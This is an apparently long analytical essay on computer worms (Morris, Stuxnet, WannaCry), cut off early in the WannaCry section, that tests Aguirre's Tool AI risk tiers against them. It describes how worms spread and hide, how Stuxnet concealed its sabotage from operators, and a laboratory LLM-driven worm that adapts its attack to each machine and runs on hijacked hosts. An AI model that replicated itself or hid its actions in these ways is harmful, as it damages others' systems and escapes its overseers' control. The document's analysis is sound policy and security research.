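# Computer worms as narrow autonomous programs: Morris, Stuxnet, WannaCry, NotPetya and AI-driven successors

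## What a computer worm is, and why narrow software is thought safer

A computer worm is a program that copies itself to other computers over a network and runs there without a person's help. The best-known worms are the Morris worm of 1988, Stuxnet, which came to light in 2010, and WannaCry and NotPetya, both from 2017. Earlier, in 1971, an experimental program called Creeper moved from machine to machine across the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and by 1979 researchers at Xerox PARC were studying worm programs for distributed computing. The name comes from John Brunner's 1975 science-fiction novel *The Shockwave Rider*.

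A classical worm can do very little and does not learn or make plans, yet a few worms have spread to machines all over the world. Some proposals for regulating AI would treat systems that do a single job less strictly, on the grounds that they are more predictable and easier to control. Worms are about as narrow as software gets, so their record is a fair test of that reasoning.

### Find a machine, get in, copy, repeat

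*A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) defines a worm as a program that spreads itself over a network by exploiting weak security or careless policy in widely used services. A US government glossary, quoted in IADC Lexicon's *Worm*, also describes the program as self-contained, meaning that it needs no other file to carry it. A virus infects a file that does not move by itself, so it generally needs someone to open that file before it can spread. The distinction is not sharp, because some worms hide inside traffic that people generate for unrelated reasons. The taxonomy still counts these as worms because the user's action is incidental. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, classes both worms and viruses as malware, the general word for malicious software.

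To spread, a worm running on one computer first needs the address of another. A very common method is scanning, which means trying network addresses in order or at random to see which respond. The Morris worm instead read the lists of other machines that each infected computer already kept. Weaver and colleagues point out that random guessing would have achieved little on the sparse internet of 1988.

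A worm can infect the machine at an address only if that machine has a vulnerability, meaning a flaw or careless setting that lets an outsider take control. A classical worm carries methods for exploiting one or a few vulnerabilities, which its author chose before release. If the machine's owner has installed patches, the software updates that remove those vulnerabilities, the worm has no other method to try and moves on to the next address.

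If the attempt succeeds, the worm copies itself to the new machine. Sometimes the transmission that breaks in also carries the whole program. With Blaster, a Windows worm of 2003, the victim machine connected back to the infecting one and downloaded the rest. How soon the new copy starts running strongly affects how fast an outbreak spreads. Email worms such as Melissa waited for someone to open an attachment, which puts them at the edge of the definition used here. The fastest worms take over services that are always running, and start immediately.

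Code Red, which spread in July 2001 through Microsoft's web server software, was one of these fast worms. According to Weaver and colleagues, it infected about 360,000 machines in roughly 12 hours. An estimated 10 million machines ran the software, but the evidence suggests that those 360,000 were essentially all the vulnerable ones that could be reached from the public internet.

A worm's payload is whatever it does on a machine besides spreading. Payloads have encrypted files, opened back doors for remote control, relayed spam and flooded websites with traffic. According to Weaver and colleagues, however, by far the most common payload is none, or one that does not work. They explain that a worm can still spread if its payload has a bug, but usually not if its spreading code does. Even without a payload, a worm can do harm. The Morris worm and Slammer, a 2003 worm, did so through the load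 that their copying put on machines and networks.

### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre, a physics professor affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, makes the most explicit case for narrow systems. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that governments should prevent the development of autonomous AI that matches or exceeds top human experts in every field, and should instead encourage what he calls Tool AI.

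Aguirre trusts narrow systems more because their scope and behaviour are more predictable. Conventional software can produce results that nobody foresaw, but its scope and behaviour are as designed. A top chess program, for example, makes moves that no human could predict, but it will not generally do anything except play chess. Aguirre says the same of narrow AI and offers this as a way to define it. With general-purpose AI, he argues, the domains in which a system works, the sorts of things it does there, and the results can all be unexpected.

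He then proposes to judge systems by three properties, each with a test for when it counts as strong:

- **Autonomy**: the system can perform many-step tasks, or take complex actions that matter in the real world, without significant human oversight. It also counts if someone could easily make it do so. Self-driving cars and financial trading bots pass, and GPT-4, OpenAI's language model of 2023, does not.
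- **Generality**: the system has a wide scope, performs tasks for which nobody deliberately trained it, and has a significant ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 passes. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, does not.
- **Intelligence**: the system matches human experts on the tasks it does best. AlphaFold passes and GPT-4 does not.

The danger, for Aguirre, lies where all three are strong at once, a region he calls the triple intersection. He writes that the gate "must remain closed" to full artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence there. The detailed rules are less absolute than the slogan. They sort systems into five risk tiers:

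| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case approved by national authorities |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case that bounds the risk of major harm, plus independent audits |
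| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Advance approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a bounded risk, plus controllability, a non-removable off-switch and other specifications |
| RT-4 | Any model that also exceeds a cap on computing power | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The outright ban would apply to computing power above a cap of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for training or 10²⁰ per second in use, and it would last until an international agreement lifted it. For a system at the triple intersection, the developer would have to make a safety case, which is a documented argument that the system is acceptably safe. Aguirre hopes that this burden of proof will be heavy enough to keep companies from building such systems until they can show that they control them.

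Liability law does the rest of the work, and the safe harbour belongs to this part. A developer of a system that is highly autonomous, general and capable would face strict liability, meaning responsibility for harm without any need for the victim to prove fault. The liability would also be joint and several: everyone responsible for the product is liable, and they sort out the shares among themselves. A developer escapes back to ordinary liability, which in the United States depends on fault, under any one of five conditions:

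- The system's training and operation stay below a computing threshold, at least ten times lower than the caps.
- It is weak, roughly below human expert level at its intended tasks.
- It is narrow, with "a fixed and quite limited scope of tasks and operations" for which its makers specifically designed and trained it.
- It is passive, with very little ability to act or to carry out complex tasks without direct human involvement, even after modest modification.
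- It comes with a guarantee of safety, security and controllability, either by proof or through a risk analysis that finds negligible expected harm.

Credible estimates are enough to meet the computing condition. The developer must submit a safety case for each of the others, which an agency or an accredited auditor has to approve. The condition for narrow systems does not mention autonomy, so a narrow system that runs entirely by itself can still qualify. Aguirre's example is the self-driving car, which would keep its existing regulation and not be subject to the enhanced liability.

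He also ranks systems that lack at least one of the three properties. The "least problematic" have only one, such as an auction-bidding bot (autonomous only), a small language model (general only), or AlphaGo, the Go-playing program (capable, but narrow and very controllable). Systems with two properties are more useful and more dangerous, and need "major efforts to manage".

Aguirre describes tools in the lower ranks as not *inherently* unsafe, which doesn't mean they are safe, and asks the reader to compare a chainsaw with a pet tiger. If a tool acts on its own, he wants a guarantee that limits its scope of action. A guarantee, in his sense, gives the probability of something happening and a reason to believe that number. He would also move some narrow systems, such as an expert virology system, up a tier because of their purpose.

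### Where a worm falls

Aguirre defines an AI system as one that learns a task from data or experience, whereas a standard program is a list of instructions. Classical worms are standard programs, so they fit his scheme only by analogy, though the analogy is close because he likens narrow AI to conventional software.

By these definitions, a classical worm has strong autonomy, because it carries out a chain of consequential steps without supervision. It has no generality, since it can't devise a new way into a machine patched against its exploits. It also lacks intelligence in Aguirre's sense, because its author supplied the skill before release. Stuxnet is the arguable case, because its makers built so much engineering knowledge into it. With only one of the three properties, a classical worm falls in tier RT-1. These properties alone therefore put NotPetya in the same tier as a program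 that bids in auctions.

This looks absurd, and Aguirre gives a partial answer in a footnote. He writes that it would be wise to forbid intrinsically dangerous AI development, and his first example is "self-replicating and evolving systems". It is unclear whether the phrase covers a program that replicates without evolving, as a classical worm does. Neither the tier table nor the list of safe-harbour conditions mentions copying. Releasing a worm would remain a crime under any of these rules, but sorting programs by three properties that are supposed to track danger puts some very destructive ones near the bottom.

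An AI system that runs by itself and is expert at breaking into computers, but at little else, has both autonomy and intelligence. It is therefore classed as RT-2, which requires registration, audits and an approved safety case. The liability rules are less strict, because a system can claim the safe harbour just by having a fixed and limited scope, which doesn't show that it would do little damage.

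Such tools are a practical concern. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that AI misuse has grown sharply in areas including cyber attacks. It adds that new models have raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1000%. Defenders can also use the discovery of these vulnerabilities, but only if they patch them in time.

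A worm that runs on a language model is harder to classify, because its job is narrow but the model inside it is general. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built one for laboratory use. It devises a separate attack for each machine it encounters, and it runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on the computers it has taken over. Aguirre warns that pushing hard on one of his properties tends to raise the others, and someone who builds a worm on such a model gets generality without having to develop it.

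### In place, in speed and in effect

When people say that a worm "got out of control", they may mean that it exceeded its author's intention in any of three ways. A worm does so *in place* when it runs on machines the author did not mean to infect, *in speed* when it copies itself faster or more often than planned, and *in effect* when its consequences differ from those the author wanted, regardless of where it ran or how fast it spread.

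Slammer is a clear example of excessive speed. Its program fit into a single network packet, so it could send copies without waiting for replies, and only the capacity of the connection limited how fast it spread. Weaver and colleagues judge that this speed was an unintended side effect of the design.

Any of the three can cause another. For example, too many copies on a machine will slow it down, even if the author didn't intend that. They are still worth distinguishing, because a safeguard against one may not prevent another. Some worms contain a target check, a test that lets the payload run only on machines that match a given description. This limits the worm's effect but not where it spreads, because the worm still copies itself to machines where the payload will never run.

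A worm can follow its instructions exactly and still exceed its author's intention in all three ways, because the outcome also depends on how many machines in the network are vulnerable, how they connect, and how much load they can bear. Being narrow limits what a worm does on each machine, but not how many machines it infects. Aguirre's chess program can surprise only on the chessboard, while a worm can spread to every vulnerable machine it can reach, and its author may have no idea how many there are.

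A classical worm's narrowness gives defenders an advantage. Such a worm depends on vulnerabilities chosen in advance, so patching them can halt it, as Guan and colleagues note of WannaCry. Defenders lose part of that advantage against a worm that finds a different way into each machine.

The evidence about worms varies in kind and quality. Analyses of recovered code, court papers and victims' accounts establish what a worm did and which limits its author built in. They are weaker evidence of what the author wanted, and so of whether the worm exceeded its author's intention. Spread models estimate how fast a worm would travel under stated assumptions. *How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) derived its model from measurements of Code Red, so the model is grounded in one real outbreak but not in current networks.

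Laboratory tests can show that an attack is possible. Guan and colleagues ran their worm on an isolated network of 33 machines that they had deliberately left vulnerable, so the test does not show how the worm would fare against a well-defended company. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) interprets the result as better evidence that such a worm can adapt than that it could stay hidden. Field observations come from real attacks, but they cover only those that somebody noticed and reported.

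## The Morris worm of 1988: a program that copied itself too fast

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that spread to thousands of computers overnight and slowed some to a standstill. The internet then linked about 60,000 machines, and its users were mostly researchers at universities, companies and government agencies.

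We know in detail how the program worked because people at several universities captured running copies and turned them back into readable code. *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988) is based on three such reconstructions, which agreed in all but minor details. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), which calls the program a virus, describes the code and the response to it from the perspective of the authors' team at MIT. Cornell and the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, also held inquiries.

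### How it spread, and what it lacked

The worm ran only on VAX and Sun-3 computers that used Berkeley versions of the Unix operating system. It exploited flaws in two programs that ran constantly in the background, one that delivered mail and one that answered requests for information about users. It also guessed passwords, first trying variations on the user's own name and then a built-in list of 432 words. People often used the same password on several machines, so a correct guess could open accounts elsewhere. The worm also took advantage of the lists many computers kept of trusted machines, whose users could log in without a password.

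After breaking into a machine, the worm placed a short program there that fetched and started the main program. The new copy then searched local files and network tables for the names of more machines to break into.

Neither Spafford nor the MIT team found a destructive payload. The worm did not delete or alter files, leave anything behind to go off later, or send out the passwords it guessed. If it guessed the administrator's password, it treated that account like any other. One routine was meant to occasionally send a single byte to a computer at Berkeley, but a programming mistake prevented it from sending anything. Spafford cautioned that the program could be considered harmless in intent only if there was a single version of it. Nobody had compared copies from different sites, but he thought a second version highly unlikely.

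Much of the code served to hide the program. The worm ran under the name of the ordinary Unix command shell, deleted its files from the disk, and replaced itself with a new process about every three minutes so that no process built up a suspicious amount of running time.

### One copy in seven

A worm that keeps infecting the same machine soon gives itself away, so Morris included a rule for thinning out duplicates. It worked like this:

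1. A new copy draws a random number when it starts. In one case in seven it skips the remaining steps, takes no further part in the thinning, and runs indefinitely.
2. Otherwise it tries to contact a copy already running on the same machine. If none answers, it takes on the job of answering later arrivals.
3. If a copy does answer, the two exchange random numbers. The newcomer has to quit if the sum is even, and the older copy if it is odd.
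4. The loser doesn't stop at once. It first collects its lists of machines and users, tries the obvious passwords on every account, and tries at least ten words from the built-in list.

Copies would have accumulated even if every step had worked perfectly. Suppose ten new copies reach a machine every hour, and a loser takes half an hour on average to quit. One in seven new copies stays permanently. Of the others, one winner and about four losers that have not yet quit are running at any time.

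| Hours | Arrivals so far | Permanent copies | Current winner | Losers still running | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.4 | 1 | 4.3 | about 7 |
| 7 | 70 | 10 | 1 | 4.3 | about 15 |
| 14 | 140 | 20 | 1 | 4.3 | about 25 |

Because of the one-in-seven exception, the total number of copies grows for as long as new ones keep arriving, instead of leveling off at about six. A smaller fraction would only have slowed the growth. At one in seventy, the machine would still have ten permanent copies after 700 arrivals.

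The real arrival rate would also have changed over time. Eichin and Rochlis point out that a machine with several copies spread the worm faster, perhaps in proportion to their number, because each copy went through its targets in a different random order. Each new copy also started without a record of which machines were already infected. A copy that ran for more than 12 hours erased its own record and could attack the same machines again.

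The rule worked much less well in practice than in the example. Any error during the check left the new copy running permanently. If several copies reached a clean machine within a few seconds, none found another to contact. They all then tried to become the copy that answers, one succeeded, and the rest stopped trying and kept running. On an overloaded machine the exchange of numbers could take too long and fail, so the rule was least reliable on machines that already had too many copies.

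The faulty thinning rule explains the overload better than the other cause Spafford gives, a loop that he says made each copy infect another machine on its local network at every pass. Spafford notes elsewhere that a bug stopped this route from working, and Eichin and Rochlis reached the same conclusion.

Spafford guesses that Morris made this exception because he feared a decoy. A defender could have run a fake copy of the worm that answered every new copy and made it quit, but a copy that never checked for others would have kept running.

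### Six thousand machines, or fewer

The worm is usually said to have infected 6,000 machines, and Eichin and Rochlis were close enough to the origin of that figure to explain it. On the evening after the release, two MIT officials told a television crew that the internet had 60,000 computers and estimated that the worm had infected 10 per cent of the 2,000 at MIT. Eichin and Rochlis write that this rate "was a pure guess". Reporters applied it to the whole internet, and some reported the result as "at least 6,000".

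There was never an official count of infected machines. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) attributes this partly to the fact that no organisation was responsible for making one. GAO also objects that other sites did not have the same proportion of vulnerable machines as MIT. Ohio State University, for example, had no infections because all its known machines were of a type the worm could not infect. GAO's summary still repeats the figure as "up to 6,000".

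A Harvard researcher who asked users over the internet estimated that the worm infected 1,000 to 3,000 machines. That estimate at least rests on reports from more than one site, but the low end looks doubtful. The worm reached most of the roughly 2,500 Unix machines at Stanford alone, according to a message from there that Eichin and Rochlis quote, though this too was someone's impression on a mailing list. Cornell's commission of inquiry could not confirm the figure of 6,000 either. It concluded only that the number was "surely in the thousands", according to the findings Comer (1989) circulated online in *a nice summary of the Cornell report*. I'd put little weight on any more precise figure.

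The cost estimates are even less reliable. The losses were mainly staff time and computing time, and the Harvard researcher estimated them at between $100,000 and $10 million. NASA's Ames Research Center estimated its own loss at $72,500 and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory at $100,000, so the losses at these two sites alone exceed his lower figure. An association of computer security firms claimed about $96 million, which the Cornell commission called "grossly exaggerated" and "self-serving".

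Most computers on the internet were never in danger, because the worm could run on only two types. Denning (1989) cautioned that an attack on an open network is weak evidence about the closed networks that carry critical operations.

### What Morris intended

On his lawyer's advice, Morris declined to speak to the Cornell commission. The criminal case, United States v. Morris, had not yet begun. The commission had to rely on his computer files, telephone records and interviews with people who knew him. Spafford had only the worm's code to work from.

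Morris fairly clearly wanted the worm to spread widely. Spafford concludes that its author designed it to infect as many machines as possible and to be hard to trace and stop. Nothing in the code kept it out of any particular network, including the military's MILNET. Mail logs at Cornell show someone testing one of its methods from 19 October, two weeks before the release, so the worm was not a sudden accident. But Morris may have released it early, since the code contained unfinished parts and obvious mistakes.

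It is harder to know how much duplication Morris expected. If he had wanted to bring machines to a halt, he would have had little reason to disguise the program or thin out its copies. Spafford infers from the thinning rule that the author didn't understand how the worm would spread, rather than that he didn't care. But Spafford also thinks the author let several copies run at once for a while to infect more machines. Both can be true if Morris accepted some duplication and badly underestimated how much there would be.

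The commission took much the same view. It found that Morris probably did not mean to destroy data, and it saw no evidence that he wanted the worm to copy itself uncontrollably. But *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* (Meredith, 1989) reports that the commission still faulted him for "reckless disregard" of the probable consequences.

The worm copied itself faster than Morris intended, and the resulting load had a greater effect than he intended. It hardly went anywhere he had not meant it to go, because he had set no limit on where it could spread. In one small exception, the short program that prepared each infection also ran on some machines of other types and slowed them down, although the worm itself could not run there.

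Spafford doubts that Morris tested the complete program before releasing it, though he concedes that testing it would not have been simple. Researchers at Xerox PARC had lost control of some of their own worms during tests.

### How people stopped it, and why warnings came late

The overload, which Morris had not planned for, also exposed the worm. Staff at MIT's Media Lab noticed strange processes after 10 p.m. on the first night, mistook them for a runaway local program, and killed them. They worked out what they were dealing with only after going out for dinner. Killing copies was not enough. The next morning, MIT's Statistics Center was still trying to clear its computers, which kept reinfecting one another.

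Shortly before 6 a.m. on Thursday, Keith Bostic of Berkeley posted a repair for the mail program. He also advised administrators to rename the compiler, the tool that turns source code into a program that can run. This stopped the worm however it reached a machine, because it needed the compiler to build itself there. By that evening a group at Purdue had found an even simpler way to block it, by creating a directory with the name the worm used for its own file.

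The flaw in the user-information program took longer to fix. A Berkeley programmer identified it at about 8 a.m. on Thursday, but his message went unread until the crisis was over, and others rediscovered the flaw that evening. Bostic posted a repair the same night, and by Friday evening most sites had removed the worm.

Many sites had meanwhile shut down their mail or left the network. Leaving the network kept the worm out, but sites that only shut down mail could still be infected in other ways. Both measures cut administrators off from the instructions they needed and delayed messages relayed through their sites. MIT and Berkeley stayed connected throughout, which let them share findings and exchange reconstructed code.

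This delayed the best early warning. At 3:34 a.m. on Thursday, Andy Sudduth of Harvard anonymously posted three precautions, one of them against a flaw that no defender had yet found. He later explained that he stayed anonymous to avoid questions about how he knew. His message went through a mail relay that was probably off the network for most of the crisis. Eichin and Rochlis put the delay at 20 hours there and another six on the way to MIT. However, the message header they reproduce shows it reaching MIT just before 6 a.m. on Saturday, about 50 hours after he sent it, when most sites no longer needed it. The Cornell commission found that Morris himself made only minimal efforts to halt the worm and told nobody in a position of responsibility.

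No one was responsible for warning others, either. People who detected the worm did not know whom to tell, according to GAO, and researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory received conflicting fixes and had no Unix expert on site to choose between them. Many administrators heard about the worm from newspapers or television. Government agencies and other groups then set up computer emergency centres, and GAO recommended a single body to coordinate security across the internet. More than a month after the release, several vendors had reportedly still not supplied patches for the two flaws.

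## Stuxnet: a program built for one plant that infected machines worldwide

Stuxnet is a Windows worm that sabotages uranium enrichment, and its target was almost certainly Iran's plant at Natanz. Unlike Morris, its developers limited where it could spread in several ways, but it still reached about 100,000 computers. VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, reported it in June 2010, when it had been spreading for at least a year.

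Most of what we know about Stuxnet comes from people who analysed its code. *Stuxnet Dossier*, from the security company Symantec (Nicolas Falliere, Liam O Murchu and Eric Chien, revised February 2011), covers nearly all of the program's parts. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), by Ralph Langner, a specialist in the security of industrial control systems, combines analysis of the code with photographs of the plant and inspectors' reports.

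Stuxnet's code does not establish who wrote it. D'Ascanio (2015), in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, reprints much of a June 2012 New York Times article in which people who had taken part told David Sanger that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet. At the time, the US government had never admitted using cyberweapons.

### Spreading code and sabotage code

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. At Natanz, Iran connected its centrifuges in groups of 164, called cascades. Its IR-1 model was an old and fragile design, and Iran tolerated constant breakages because it could build centrifuges faster than they failed. Small industrial computers called controllers ran the motors and valves. Engineers program such controllers with Siemens software called Step 7 on ordinary Windows computers, many of which never connect to the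 internet.

The attack therefore had to pass through ordinary Windows computers before it could damage anything. According to Symantec, Stuxnet could spread by USB stick, through flaws in two Windows services, through shared folders, through a Siemens database program and inside Step 7 project files. When two copies were on the same local network, the older one updated itself from the newer. Langner stresses that Stuxnet never tried random internet addresses and moved only between computers that shared a network or USB sticks.

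The sabotage code came into play much later in the chain:

1. On a computer with Step 7, Stuxnet replaced the file through which the software communicates with controllers. It could then alter what went to a controller and hide the alteration from the engineer.
2. When the computer connected to a controller, Stuxnet checked the model and the equipment attached to it.
3. If both matched a stored description, it loaded its own code onto the controller.
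4. That code watched the motors for about 13 days and then raised their frequency to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes. The normal value was about 1,064.
5. Some 27 days later it ordered the motors down to 2 hertz and back up again, which took 50 minutes. After another 27 days the cycle started over.

The motors may never have reached these extremes. The Institute for Science and International Security (2010, also reprinted in D'Ascanio), a Washington think tank, notes that 15 minutes may be too short to reach the top speed, and that the slowdown may have lowered the motors' frequency by less than 200 hertz. Langner adds that an IR-1 rotor vibrates at certain speeds as it speeds up and slows down, and can break each time it passes through them.

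Operators would have seen normal speeds on their screens throughout. Symantec says Stuxnet played back recorded values. Langner disagrees and says that in this attack the readings stopped updating, which looked the same because the speed was normally constant. He attributes the playback to an older attack that the later versions still carried in disabled form.

*Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, describes a version that was already circulating in November 2007. It closed valves at Natanz and spread only through infected Step 7 project files. Versions from 2009 spread more aggressively and attacked motor speed. Langner infers that the attackers had lost their way of getting the program directly onto authorised staff's computers, or that other contractors, whom they could not reach, maintained the speed controls.

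The new methods also made the worm easier to find. Stuxnet now used four flaws that Microsoft had not yet patched and carried stolen digital certificates so that Windows would accept it as legitimate software. Langner thinks any antivirus researcher who saw these features could tell the worm was something big, whereas the earlier version looked like an ordinary project file, or at worst a pirated one.

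### Which limits held

The target check was the most elaborate limit. The controller had to be a particular Siemens model connected to at least 33 frequency converters, which set the speed of motors. The converters had to come from either of two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian, and the motors had to run at between 807 and 1,210 hertz. The code counted reports of such speeds, up to 60 a minute. The count had to rise from 1,187,136 to 2,299,104, which took nearly 13 days at the full rate. In later rounds the count started from zero, so the wait was about 27 days.

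As far as anyone has reported, this check worked. Symantec recorded infections in more than 155 countries but describes no sabotage at any other plant. However, an operator might not have recognised sabotage, and the check looked for particular equipment rather than a location, so another plant with the same equipment would have passed. Symantec also found that the remaining code of the disabled valve attack could still write to a larger Siemens controller without first checking for particular equipment, and in an unlucky case might have corrupted one.

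The limit on USB sticks did much less. Stuxnet deleted itself from a stick after the stick had infected three computers, and an infected computer stopped copying the worm to sticks after 21 days. Neither rule limited the total, because each newly infected computer could infect more sticks. If every stick infected three computers and each of those infected one new stick, the tenth round alone would add 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, computers. The limit on sticks also didn't apply to spreading over local networks.

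The code probably worked as written. Symantec found that most of the infection chains it recorded ran from one computer to just one other. It attributed this partly to the limit on USB sticks, but thought a bigger reason was that it had recovered only a small share of the copies.

Stuxnet's expiry date was 24 June 2012, after which a copy would no longer install itself or infect USB sticks. That was two years after the worm's discovery, too late to keep it in Iran. Individual methods of spreading had their own cut-off dates. The one that used a flaw in Windows printing stopped on 1 June 2011, while another was set to stop in 2030. Symantec's dossier shows that the expiry instruction existed, but it came out too early to show whether every copy stopped. The date checks it describes ran on the Windows computers, so they would not have removed code from a controller.

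Stuxnet's creators also had some remote control. Infected computers with an internet connection reported to two servers and could download new code from them, and Stuxnet contained a routine for removing itself from Windows. But Langner found nothing that could switch off the code on an infected controller. He thought the creators were technically unable to call off the attack and could at most have stopped sending out new versions. In August 2010 Iran blocked connections to the servers, so the creators could no longer reach the copies there through them.

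### A hundred thousand computers

Symantec began monitoring traffic to those servers on 20 July 2010 and had counted about 100,000 infected computers by 29 September. About 60 per cent were in Iran, and the remaining 40,000 or so were in other countries.

The true total was higher because the count missed computers that could not reach the servers. Symantec also saw no new infections from Iran after 22 August, most likely because of the block. *Stuxnet* (2014), by the Russian security company Kaspersky, mentions hundreds of thousands of infected computers but gives no exact count.

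Most of the machines Stuxnet infected had nothing to do with centrifuges, but it still hid its files deep in their operating systems. Until the attackers lost control of the servers Stuxnet reported to, they could also run any program on a connected machine. Symantec saw no sign that they used this access to send anything further.

### How it got out

Officials who spoke to Sanger said that the worm was never meant to leave Natanz. By their account, an error in the code let it spread to an engineer's computer while that computer was connected to the centrifuges. The engineer later connected the computer to the internet, and the worm did not detect that its environment had changed. One official told President Obama that the Israelis had probably made the modification that let the worm escape.

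Langner writes that this story "cannot be true". An infected controller holds only the sabotage code, not the code that spreads the worm, so it could not have infected a laptop. That rules out the story as the officials told it, but an engineer's laptop could still have caught the worm from another Windows computer inside the plant.

The worm's own records indicate that its spread began outside Natanz. Each copy carried a log of the computers that its line of infection had passed through, back to the first one. Symantec used the logs from 3,280 copies to trace 12,000 infections to ten initial ones, at five organisations with a presence in Iran. Kaspersky named the five using its own collection of more than 2,000 files. Four were industrial automation companies, and the fifth was probably Kalaye Electric, where Iran had developed and tested its centrifuges.

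The infection that went around the world began on 23 March 2010 at Behpajooh, an automation company in Isfahan. A month later the worm reached a network that Kaspersky believes belonged to Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker, which had links to dozens of other enterprises. By July this infection had reached companies in Russia and Belarus. Langner explains that such a chain can cross borders when a contractor carries an infected laptop from one client to the next, other contractors pick up the worm there, and eventually somebody connects to a distant office over a virtual private network.

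Stuxnet's spread seems to have depended more on where a copy started than on any change in the code. The attackers infected Behpajooh again in May 2010 with an almost identical version, which hardly spread, though it had only five weeks before VirusBlokAda's report. For two of the companies infected in 2009, Kaspersky's logs contain no record of a copy leaving the company's network.

These records cover only 12,000 infections, about an eighth of those Symantec counted, and a separate leak from Natanz could have left no copy for analysts to find. Langner (2011) found Symantec's tracing plausible but had no access to the data. Still, spread from the contractors explains the worldwide infections without any leak from the plant, and the evidence for it is much better than a newspaper's summary of what officials remembered from a briefing.

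Whether Stuxnet's developers were surprised is less clear. Because infected computers reported their names and addresses, Langner concludes that the developers expected Stuxnet to reach uninvolved systems and accepted it. Symantec also thinks they may have accepted the extra infections in order to reach their target, although it calls those infections unintentional. Kaspersky says that the developers lost control through "certain errors or design flaws". Perhaps the people who briefed the president didn't understand the risk, even though those who wrote the spreading code did. Stuxnet clearly spread beyond its target location, and its developers probably foresaw some of that spread, though not to 155 countries.

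### How many centrifuges

Nobody has established how many centrifuges Stuxnet destroyed. The usual figure is 1,000, but the two main sources for it disagree about the date.

International inspectors counted a peak of 8,692 installed centrifuges in November 2009, according to The Christian Science Monitor. By February 2010, Iran had disconnected about 1,000 of them. The institute concluded that these had broken and that Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation, but said questions remained. The officials Sanger cited also put the loss at nearly 1,000 centrifuges, out of 5,000 then running, but dated it to the summer of 2010, a few weeks after the worm was discovered.

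The totals differ because one counts installed machines and the other counts running ones. The dates can't both be right if this was a single loss, and the inspectors' figures support the earlier date. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, raised Stuxnet as a possible cause of a halt to enrichment that inspectors reported in November 2010, but the halt was unexplained and doesn't show how many machines broke.

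The size of the reported loss is consistent with Stuxnet's design. Langner says Stuxnet could coordinate its attack across up to six cascades, which at 164 centrifuges each makes 984. This is at best weak evidence, because the reported loss is a round number and IR-1s often broke anyway. Langner cautions that nobody has published how many controllers were infected, and that the trouble in 2009 could have had another cause. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted only that software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges".

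Stuxnet had a modest effect on Iran's supply of enriched uranium. *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on*, a 2011 report in Dawn, gives the institute's later assessment that the worm helped slow the nuclear programme but did not stop the stockpile from growing. The institute also said in that assessment, quoted in flyingpenguin's *Stuxnet Failed to Stop or Delay LEU*, that centrifuges may be harder to destroy by cyber attack than people often believe. In *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz*, Albright and Walrond (2011) found that monthly output had increased to about 150 kilograms, but that Iran needed disproportionately more centrifuges to produce it.

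Langner nevertheless estimates that Stuxnet set the programme back by two years, and he argues that the attackers never wanted mass destruction. The attack on motor speed left the plant's protection system working, although the attackers already had code that could have disabled it. Iran also kept a large stock of spare centrifuges, so he thinks even destroying every running machine would not have delayed the programme by more than two years. One of Sanger's sources likewise said the plan was for the Iranians to blame bad parts or their own incompetence. There is no sign that the physical damage, at Natanz or anywhere else, went further than the attackers wanted.

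### What others could learn from it

Stuxnet's discovery also allowed anyone who could analyse a copy to learn its methods. Langner's main warning is that its tactics could be used against other targets, even though the attack itself was specific to one plant. Attackers could learn from it to look for a plant's physical weaknesses before those in its computers, and to approach a well-guarded site through its contractors.

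Symantec was less worried. It considered Stuxnet so complex that few attackers could produce anything similar, and therefore expected few imitations. Langner agreed that building Stuxnet took the resources of a state, but he thought they were needed mainly to gather intelligence and to test the program on a working cascade with real uranium gas. Power stations and chemical plants are easier to study because many of them use the same standard equipment. He also expected others to package the techniques into tools. Dark Reading's *Stuxnet's Earlier Version Much More Powerful And Dangerous, New Analysis Finds* quotes him as saying that the skill needed to assemble an attack would then "drop dramatically".

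The first close relative of Stuxnet to appear is weak evidence of this. *W32.Duqu* (Chien, OMurchu and Falliere, 2012) describes a nearly identical program, found in October 2011, that spied instead of sabotaging. The paper attributes the program to Stuxnet's creators or to someone with access to the original source code, not to strangers who had studied the public copies. Strangers could still study those copies, even after the expiry date stopped them from running.

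## WannaCry: a worm without a chosen target, halted by a domain name

WannaCry is a Windows worm that encrypts a computer's files and demands a ransom in bitcoin to restore them. It broke out on 12 May 2017 and reached organisations across the world within hours. Unlike Stuxnet, it did not check for a particular target, so its payload could run on any computer it infected. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher who writes as MalwareTech, halted most of the damage the same day by registering a domain name, though he did not know at the time that this would stop anything.

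### Patch, leak, outbreak

The US National Security Agency (NSA) knew of a flaw in the Windows network file-sharing service and had written an exploit for it called EternalBlue. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. In April a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked NSA exploits, as IBTimes UK reported, and EternalBlue was among them. WannaCry appeared about four weeks later.

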